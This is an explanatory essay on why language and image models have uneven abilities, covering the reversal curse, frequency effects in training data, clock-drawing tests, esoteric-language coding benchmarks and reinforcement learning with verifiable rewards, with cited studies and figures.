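### Facts learned in one direction

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict text only in the forward direction, so the model can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, for example that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences put the description before the name, as in this example, and the question gave the description ("Who is the composer of…?"), the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. For other facts, the training sentences put the name first, and the model scored 0% when asked for the names from the descriptions. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

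The loss formula makes it less surprising that a model trained on "A is B" can fail to recall A when it sees B. The sentence adds terms to the loss for the probability of B's tokens after A, but none for the probability of A after B, so training on it never directly rewards that recall.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, but it is what we would expect if most text that mentions the mother is about the son.

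A model can answer the reverse question when "A is B" is in the prompt, so it doesn't lack the logic. The failure concerns facts stored in the weights during training. It should matter little to someone who pastes in a program and asks for a review, since the code is in the prompt.

Later experiments confirm that the objective is at least part of the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, an ordinary next-token model, with GLM, whose training involves filling in blanks. On the same reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversed questions. The researchers also argue that more ordinary text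 won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even trillions of tokens may contain them in only one order.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide some of the words and have the model restore them. Ordinary training stayed near 0% on reversed questions. On a set of invented celebrities, the two alternatives reached 86.4% and 45%, but both fell back to 0% when the researchers changed the training so that the model never had to restore the name it would later be asked for. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, training on forward facts alone leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero.

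The fix may be shallower than it looks, because the repaired models seem to store a fact and its reverse as two separate facts, where a person would have one. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' internal representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and they found no consistent step leading from one to the other. They looked only for simple, linear relationships, so they could have missed a more complicated one.

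Models also shouldn't reverse everything they learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), which studies language models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, stresses that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, a model that learns that every dog is a mammal would be wrong to conclude that every mammal is a dog.

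None of these experiments used a frontier model of late 2026, and developers may well have added reversed examples to their training data. Today the problem is most likely to appear when a model has to recall an obscure fact from memory and people nearly always write that fact in the same order.

### Two models small enough to inspect

Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model's failure comes from its training objective, since they don't have the training data. Two small experiments from autumn 2026 avoid this problem because the researchers made all the data themselves.

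In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT-style network on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one for each move and a full stop. The network learned to predict the next token in these sentences. Training rewarded it only for continuing a sentence as the algorithm would have, not for solving the puzzle.

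The network solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played, and it can't have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It did the same on a board that was already solved, instead of writing the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

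The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would probably contain none. Every training solution passes through a nearly solved board at the end, so the network had been trained on the last move a million times. But that position always came after a long series of moves, never as the starting board. The network had learned to continue the algorithm's solutions, which on random boards is indistinguishable from knowing how to solve the puzzle.

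Large language models are unlikely to have such a clear gap in their training, because they learn from varied text that includes easy problems as well as hard ones. Adding easy boards to Bhatia's data would probably fill the gap there too. But in any model that learns by imitation, including a language model, success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked inside the network at the intermediate steps that a task requires. Each board in the experiment has four weights placed in five slots, and only the total in the first slot determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The next board is twice as likely to be low as high when the mode is off, and twice as likely to be high as low when it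 is on. The network takes the weights as input and learns to predict whether the next board will be low, neutral or high.

To predict well, the network has to do something like adding up the weights, though it is never explicitly trained to. Tsiokos tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity off a network's internal values. The probe could read the total in the first slot on 26% to 37% of boards before training and 97% to 98% afterwards. For the other four slots, which have no bearing on the prediction, its success rate fell from 24% to 37% before training to 5% to 10% afterwards. In a different version of the game, where any slot could matter, the probe could read all five totals on 88% to 95% of boards. The network seems to learn the parts of the arithmetic that lower its loss, and the rest becomes harder to find.

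The networks did not fully learn even the useful part. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 boards that the networks misread were close to the cutoffs between low, neutral and high, although such boards make up less than 4% of the total. The networks also made mistakes about the hidden mode. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially built sequences their predicted odds were off by 0.25, the full difference between the two modes. These sequences included runs of up to eight neutral boards, during which a network has to retain the mode without any reminder. A neutral board comes up a quarter of the time, so the chance of eight in a row is about one in 65,000, and failures there barely affect the average error in ordinary play. As in the bug example, the rare case matters but contributes almost nothing to the loss.

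Tsiokos also found that a network can have knowledge without using it or retaining it through further training. When he trained networks to output the totals as well, they computed them mostly correctly but still misread many boards. Feeding the totals back into the prediction cut the misreadings by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. He also started with a network that computed every total perfectly and trained it on the prediction alone. After a single update, it got only between 2 and 13 of 128 test boards completely right, depending on the run.

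These networks have about 40,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as GPT-3, and Tsiokos leaves it to future tests whether larger systems behave the same way. The effect may be milder in larger systems because predicting text of every kind requires many intermediate quantities, which makes it more like the version of the game where every slot matters. But some quantities will still rarely be needed to predict text, and those used for spelling backwards may be among them.

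Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn this idea into a general theory. They treat training as a limited budget of updates and derive uneven abilities from an uneven division of that budget. The derivation assumes that no update makes any ability worse during the period in question. Researchers could test this by measuring a set of abilities before and after individual updates. Tsiokos's ruined totals would already violate the assumption if computing them counts as an ability, but Shu and Wei leave that choice to whoever applies the theory. They do make a testable prediction that how unevenly the updates are divided early in training should be a better predictor of how uneven the abilities become than model size is.

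## How do the training data shape what a model does well?

The shift ciphers GPT-4 could decode were the ones most common on the web. So to explain why a model does some tasks well and others badly, we also have to look at its training data, starting with how often each kind of task appears.

### How often a thing appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this in 24 image generators and 10 CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits a picture and can recognise objects that way. The models had learned from five public collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. The researchers took 4,029 concepts from existing tests, mostly objects such as goldfish. For each concept, they counted the training pictures whose captions mentioned it and in which an image-tagging model also found it.

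Performance on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of that count:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Suppose a model's score on a concept rises by 10 points (an invented figure) with each tenfold increase in the number of image-text training pairs that contain the concept. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 then adds 10 points and takes 900 new pairs, while the next 10 points take 9,000. At that rate, raising a score from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as many pairs.

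If the formula holds, collecting more of everything does nothing for unevenness. Doubling the whole collection doubles n for every concept, so every score rises by the same 3 points and the gap between goldfish and some obscure bird stays where it was. Targeted collecting does much better. Ten thousand new pictures would add about 20 points for a concept that had 100 and 0.04 points for one that had a million. (Scores can't go above 100%, so the line has to flatten eventually, and rare concepts could then catch up.)

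More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. Concepts that were rare in one collection also tended to be rare in the others. Across the four collections compared, the correlation in concept frequency for each pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, presumably because they all come from the web. Models from competing developers should therefore tend to have some of the same weak spots.

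Models may also do worse on rare concepts because those concepts are harder to recognize. Udandarao and colleagues collected test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake, which is probably difficult to tell from other small snakes however many pictures one has seen. 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, and some of that drop could be due to difficulty. The researchers ruled out another explanation, that models do well on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million, and the straight line remained.

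The evidence is weaker for image generation than for recognition. The main score was an automatic rating of how attractive a picture looked, so a beautiful picture of the wrong bird can score well. Human ratings showed a similar trend, but the generators tested were early ones, such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) separates the effect of frequency from that of difficulty by setting the frequency directly. The researchers inserted examples of a chosen task into the training data of OLMo, an open language model, at controlled rates. The task was the same at every rate, so its difficulty couldn't explain the differences. Larger networks learned it at low rates at which smaller ones failed, so size can make up for some rarity. Udandarao and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP, where higher-capacity models were closing the gap on rare concepts.

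There is also evidence against a simple frequency rule. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined 1,270 criteria for text, such as "active voice", and found no correlation between when models acquired a criterion and how often its name appeared in the training data. The researchers may have counted the wrong thing for this purpose, since a criterion's name can be rare while examples of it are common, or the reverse. A page written in the active voice, for instance, hardly ever contains the words "active voice". Udandarao and colleagues, by contrast, counted the pictures as well as the words.

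It is also risky to extend a straight line far beyond the data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined a related kind of forecast, which predicts a large model's task scores from the pretraining loss of smaller models. A straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

### What the captions leave out

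An image generator learns from pictures paired with text, so it can learn to follow a word only if that word describes something about the picture. Many web captions are alt text, the short description that a website stores with an image, which people often write as a placeholder. Udandarao and colleagues found that the caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% of the pairs in one collection and 36% in another.

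An accurate caption can leave out details that a model needs to learn. Suppose a shop captions a photo of four mugs, with a blue one on the left, "handmade stoneware mugs". The caption names the objects but doesn't help a model learn what "four", "blue" or "left" means. A model trained on millions of such pairs could learn to make good images of mugs and still get the number wrong, and more pictures with similar captions wouldn't help much.

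Developers can rewrite the captions instead. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's 2023 report on its image generator DALL-E 3, describes an early large-scale attempt. The researchers trained a captioning model to write long descriptions of the training pictures, then trained the generator mostly on those descriptions. The generator followed requests better as a result, but it was still unreliable at placing one object to the left of or behind another. The researchers pointed out that their captioning model was unreliable about positions too.

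Clocks are a convenient test of whether an image generator follows a request, because the time shown is either right or wrong. Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, and a caption such as "men's steel watch" doesn't mention the time. A model trained on these pictures would probably draw 10:10 by default and learn little about what 2:35 looks like.

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for pictures of three identical clocks without specifying a time. All three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 models that were current as of October 2026 for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

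| Request to the 20 current models | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of the hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Same description plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

(Two of the models couldn't take a drawing, so the last row covers 18.)

Some models nearly always draw the requested times correctly, and others never do. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst got every time right, while Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max set every clock to 10:10 whatever the request said. Because of this split, correct clocks tended to appear in the same pictures. With the times in digits, 43% of the individual clocks were right. If each clock had that chance independently, all three would be right in about 8% of the pictures, but they were right in 34%.

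A model can often draw clocks at 10:10 by default and still follow instructions to draw another time. Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but got all nine pictures right when given the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 drew only 6 of 27 clocks at 10:10, but got none of its nine pictures right. The weaker models seem to lack the connection between the words and the position of the hands. MAI Image 2.5 went from zero correct pictures to nine out of nine once it had a drawing to copy, so it could draw the hands in those positions. In an earlier trial, Seedream 4 4K printed the three requested times in the clocks' date windows and left the hands at 10:10.

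We would expect this if captions rarely mention the time, but Cazzaniga didn't test where the habit comes from. Some of the clocks were also plainer in the drawings, which may have made them easier to get right.

A second measurement suggests that the problem doesn't always shrink with a new release. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), 26% of the clocks from Flux.1 and 48% of those from its successor, Flux.2, showed 10:10, although the requested times varied.

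### Why code is such good training material

Public code repositories, the project folders that programmers share on sites such as GitHub, are unusually rich training data for a language model. One reason is that a program must include every necessary step to work, while a caption can leave out almost everything about a picture and still be a normal caption.

Code repositories are long and consistent. A name defined in one file has to mean the same thing in another, so predicting the next token often requires keeping track of something thousands of tokens back. Code can also be run, which lets developers discard programs that crash and keep those that pass their tests.

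Many code repositories record how the code developed. A user reports a bug, a programmer proposes a change, a colleague objects to a line of it, and the programmer corrects the line. Training data that include this sequence contain a fault, an explanation of it and a repair, which is close to a worked example of code review. Paintings rarely come with a record of each mistake and how the artist fixed it.

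Language models have a great deal of code to train on. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, counted 684,596 GitHub repositories tagged as Python and 648,084 tagged as JavaScript. These counts leave out the many projects that have no tag.

Training on code also seems to improve performance on tasks other than programming. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a model trained on text and code with models trained on text alone. The model trained on both did better on most of the reasoning tasks, although most of the tasks did not involve programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews studies with similar results across models of different sizes and designs. Some of these studies attribute the improvement to the structure of code, which already breaks a problem into steps that can be checked.

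The size of the benefit is harder to measure. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) points out that one experiment, which found worse question answering after removing code from the training data, didn't control for the amount of data. A model that gets less code and nothing in its place has less to learn from, so it might have done worse whatever the researchers had removed. A fair test replaces the code with an equal amount of other text. This also shows what a model loses by training on code, because when the amount of training is fixed, every extra page of code displaces a page about something else.

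### Do models reason or recite?

If skill follows the data this closely, a high score might show only that a model has seen a task many times. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. The same method still solved each task, so a model that had learned it in general form should do about as well as before.

One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9 there is no digit 9, so one carries at nine instead of ten, and 27 + 62 makes 100. These are GPT-4's scores:

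| GPT-4's accuracy at two-digit addition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a step-by-step prompt | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 does far worse in base 9 than in base 10. Misunderstanding the question isn't the main reason, since it could say which number comes next in base 9 at least 90% of the time. The training data seem to explain why, without worked examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarely used.

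GPT-4's improvement with worked examples suggests that it wasn't only reciting. Sixteen examples raised its accuracy on base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4%. It can't have learned addition from sixteen sums, so it must already have had most of the procedure and needed help applying it to an unusual base. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting aren't mutually exclusive, and they found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too.

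The same weakness appeared in programming. Python numbers the items in a list from 0. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write programs in an invented version of Python that counts from 1, as some real languages do. On the problems where this makes a difference, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

People would probably stumble over base 9 too. Wu and colleagues expected that people could manage it given enough time, but they didn't test any. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did test people, using riddles with the trick taken out. In one real riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

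Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 adults averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. When a model could do so, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. This is better evidence of reciting than a drop in the average score, because it connects the errors to particular texts the models had memorised.

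The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they had to answer immediately, without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91% right across both sets, so the weakness varied between models even under these conditions.

Failure on an altered task is weaker evidence that a model was reciting a memorized answer if the change also made the task harder. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) gave models a textbook problem that asked them to design a simple abstract machine that accepts some strings of letters and rejects others. All the models solved it, and all failed a new variant when prompted directly. But the variant had an extra condition, so it was harder as well as less familiar.

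*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) suggests that models are more likely to fall back on what they remember when a question requires more than a simple lookup. It tested models on databases in which the researchers had replaced true facts with false ones. GPT-5.4-Mini did no worse on the false version than on the true one when a question required reading a single cell, but it did 10 to 19 points worse when a question required combining tables or longer reasoning. Stronger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. A model reviewing a program with unusual conventions could plausibly go wrong in the same way, reading each line correctly but reverting to the usual convention partway through a long chain of reasoning.

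### Programming in languages with few examples

Unfamiliar programming languages allow a harsher test, because researchers can keep the problem the same while using a language with almost no training data. Programmers invented languages such as Brainfuck and Befunge mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In principle it can express any program that Python can.

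*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the full rules of Brainfuck and Befunge, along with examples, and tested them on tasks that are trivial in Python. The models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. With one example, five of the six printed a two-letter word in Brainfuck at most 3% of the time, while the reasoning model o1 did so 71% of the time. o1 also copied a five-letter input correctly 95% of the time, but it sorted a list of five items correctly only 1% of the time.

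Sharma and Chopra tested stronger models a year later. The best solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model scored above 11.2% in any of five unusual languages, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running the code. Three worked examples raised scores by less than a point on average.

Rarity can't explain the whole gap of almost 90 points. Brainfuck has 2,028 tagged repositories on GitHub and Befunge-98 has only 86, yet the best score was higher in Befunge-98 (11.2% against 6.2%). The gap also reflects the difficulty of these languages, which are hard by design. A good Python programmer who had just read the manual would struggle with them too.

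In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, the same group (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let the models edit files, run code any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem, and much of the gap disappeared. GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. In Brainfuck, it solved 98.8% of the problems, up from 2.5% with the manual alone. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Weaker models benefited much less from the tools. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 32.5% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

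The two strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, though nobody had suggested this. When the researchers banned the method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the advantage came from working in a familiar language.

Writing Brainfuck generators let the models turn a problem they were bad at into one they were good at. They probably weren't reciting the generators, since there can't be many in the training data. But the approach still depended on languages with plenty of training data, and the score of 27 or 29 out of 80 is probably a fairer measure of how well the models had learned Brainfuck itself.

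Written advice describing the trick didn't help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. The model solved 64 once it had a small library of Python helper code, so it seems to have lacked the code more than the idea.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) discusses Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle with the familiar words replaced. The performance of ordinary chat models falls to almost zero on it, while reasoning models such as o1 keep much of theirs.

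A shortage of training data for a programming language may now partly mean a higher bill for programmers who use current coding assistants. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compared five recent models on problems of matched difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and found that token use varied a lot between languages. In unfamiliar languages, the models repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile, and sometimes worked out the solution in Python first.

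## Why has reinforcement learning favoured code and mathematics?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what programmers write, whether or not the program works. Since late 2024, developers have added a long stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) attributes most of that year's progress to this stage. Models stayed about the same size, but their reinforcement learning runs became much longer.

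### One round of training

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of adding the prime numbers below 20. The model writes several solutions, each with its final answer in a box. A short program extracts the answers and compares them with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful solutions more probable and the others less probable. This cycle repeats, sometimes returning to the same problems hundreds of times.

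For code, the checker runs the program on a set of tests. For example, a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number has to return 55 for n = 10. Any program that passes all the tests earns the reward, so nobody has to supply a reference solution.

One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula for this score, the advantage:

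advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The rarer a success is, the harder the algorithm pushes the model towards it:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
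|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, therefore had each model try every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. Their smaller models solved none of the graph puzzles, so they had to use larger models for those.

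This limits what the method can teach from scratch. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success. Pretraining or worked examples must first get the model to succeed occasionally.

Above that point, the reward can correct a weakness of next-token training, which gives the name of a faulty variable no more weight than any other token. If the model has to fix a bug and a test suite checks the fix, the model gets no reward for changing the wrong variable, however well it writes the rest of its answer.

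### What a model can practise

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy lists three conditions for this kind of practice: it must be possible to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. Code and mathematics meet all three. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) can be reset for every attempt, and a computer can check millions of answers against an answer key.

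A business plan meets none of them very well. Testing Fable's plan to sell news of upcoming park and water projects properly would mean launching the business and waiting a year, and nobody could repeat the test under the same market conditions. A model can produce thousands of essays or pictures, but these are hard to reward accurately. Many different pictures of a harbour at dusk can be good, and a program that compared each attempt with one reference picture would penalise a fine painting for having a boat in a different place. Lambert makes the same point with an explanation of opportunity cost, which someone has to judge for clarity, completeness and helpfulness.

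Even in mathematics and code, the checks are sometimes wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it writes the answer in an unexpected format. A buggy program can also pass a short test suite. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate solutions, and found that reinforcement learning helped less with code than with mathematics, partly, the paper suggests, because the tests were unreliable.

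How many wrong training answers a model can tolerate seems to depend on what it has already learned. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. A Llama model learning mathematics and a Qwen model learning graph puzzles did worse on new problems once half or more of the training answers were wrong. Qwen models, which were pretrained on far more mathematics, were less affected by wrong answers in that subject.

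### Karpathy's two conditions

Karpathy explains jagged abilities by whether a task can be checked automatically. Models improve rapidly at tasks with an automatic check, possibly beyond the level of top experts, while for creative and strategic work they have to rely on imitation or on whatever carries over from other training. In an April 2026 talk, he added a second condition, describing the pattern as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Code is valuable, so AI companies build many training environments for it. Plenty of other tasks would be just as easy to check, but nobody has built environments for them.

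Karpathy's example of the second condition is chess, at which models improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes this to someone at OpenAI having decided to add a large amount of chess data to pretraining, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. His example of a remaining weakness is a model that can restructure 100,000 lines of code but advises walking to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to get there too. He also finds that models write code that works but is bloated and awkward, probably because training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough. That would fit the gaps in taste that Mollick noticed.

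Benchmark questions have checkable answers, so they are easy to turn into training problems. Karpathy thinks companies do this routinely, by building training environments similar to the benchmarks. If he is right, benchmark scores probably overstate how widely models have improved.

The argument is plausible, but the chess story supports only half of it, because adding games to pretraining doesn't involve automatic rewards. The second condition is also hard to disprove, because outsiders can't see what a company trained on and can attribute any failure to the company's lack of interest. A better test is to train a model on one kind of problem and measure how its performance changes on other kinds. If reinforcement learning produces the peaks in ability, most of the improvement should be on problems similar to the training problems.

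### Does practice in one subject help with others?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what code does without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and then on all 18,000 together.

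Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another domain, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already covered the first three well, so almost any practice brought out that knowledge. Difficulty may be part of the explanation, because scores on the hardest mathematics and programming tests also rose little with training in other domains. Mixed training did about as well in each domain as training in that domain alone, and sometimes better.

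They also compared finished models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter network. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the AIME 2024 but 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to fill in a grid. Cheng and colleagues' own model had practised all six domains and scored 34.9% and 45.2%. Both tests have answers that a program can check, so this is a good case for Karpathy's second condition: what differed was whether anyone had included the puzzles. (A score of 0.5% on a test that gives partial credit is so low that the model may also have had trouble with the answer format.)

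Training on one skill can even harm another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on the harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range. But it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found more transfer. They first tested over 20 public reasoning models. Many did well in mathematics without doing better elsewhere, but those trained with reinforcement learning transferred more. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions and rewarded another for reaching correct answers in its own attempts.

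| Average score on four tests each | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, including code | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation had similar effects on mathematics but very different effects on everyday tasks. A likely reason is that a model learning from its own attempts doesn't have to change as much. Huan and colleagues compared the models' token probabilities before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had shifted them far less than imitation had.

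The second row of the table overstates the gains from both methods. One of its four tests, on planning, rose from 10.7% to over 65% with either kind of training, which looks more like the model learning how to answer the questions than like mathematical skill carrying over. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6% to 46.2% after reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% after imitation.

Low starting scores are a common problem in these experiments. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to find counterexamples, and its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and then to 65% after reinforcement learning. But *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured 71.6% on the same benchmark for a base model of the same family and size with no further training.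 The 13% is therefore probably due more to the prompt than to the model's mathematical ability.

Yin and colleagues' own experiment is the hardest to reconcile with a simple version of Karpathy's argument. Most comparisons change both the training problems and the type of reward, so the researchers varied them separately, using 5,000 prompts in each run. One run used mathematics problems with an answer check. Another used ordinary chat requests and a preference model, which was given no correct answers and instead learned from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply they would prefer.

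| Test | Before | Mathematics with answer check | Chat with preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| MBPP (code) | 44.1% | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat improved mathematical performance almost as much as training on mathematics did. Both also improved coding, although the mathematics problems contained almost no programming. Training with checked answers still worked better on the hardest problems. On MATH-500, Yin and colleagues confirmed that most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier formatting.

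So a small model can make its first gains in mathematics without an automatic check. But these runs took only about three hours on eight graphics processors. Karpathy's argument is about much longer training, which he thinks automatic checks make possible because a model can't easily cheat them. We can't tell from such short runs whether a preference model would have kept working over months of training.

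### New ability or better reliability?

Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to start from, so perhaps it only makes a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

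Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model produce good solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that imitating a stronger model could widen that range, although this method damaged everyday abilities in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

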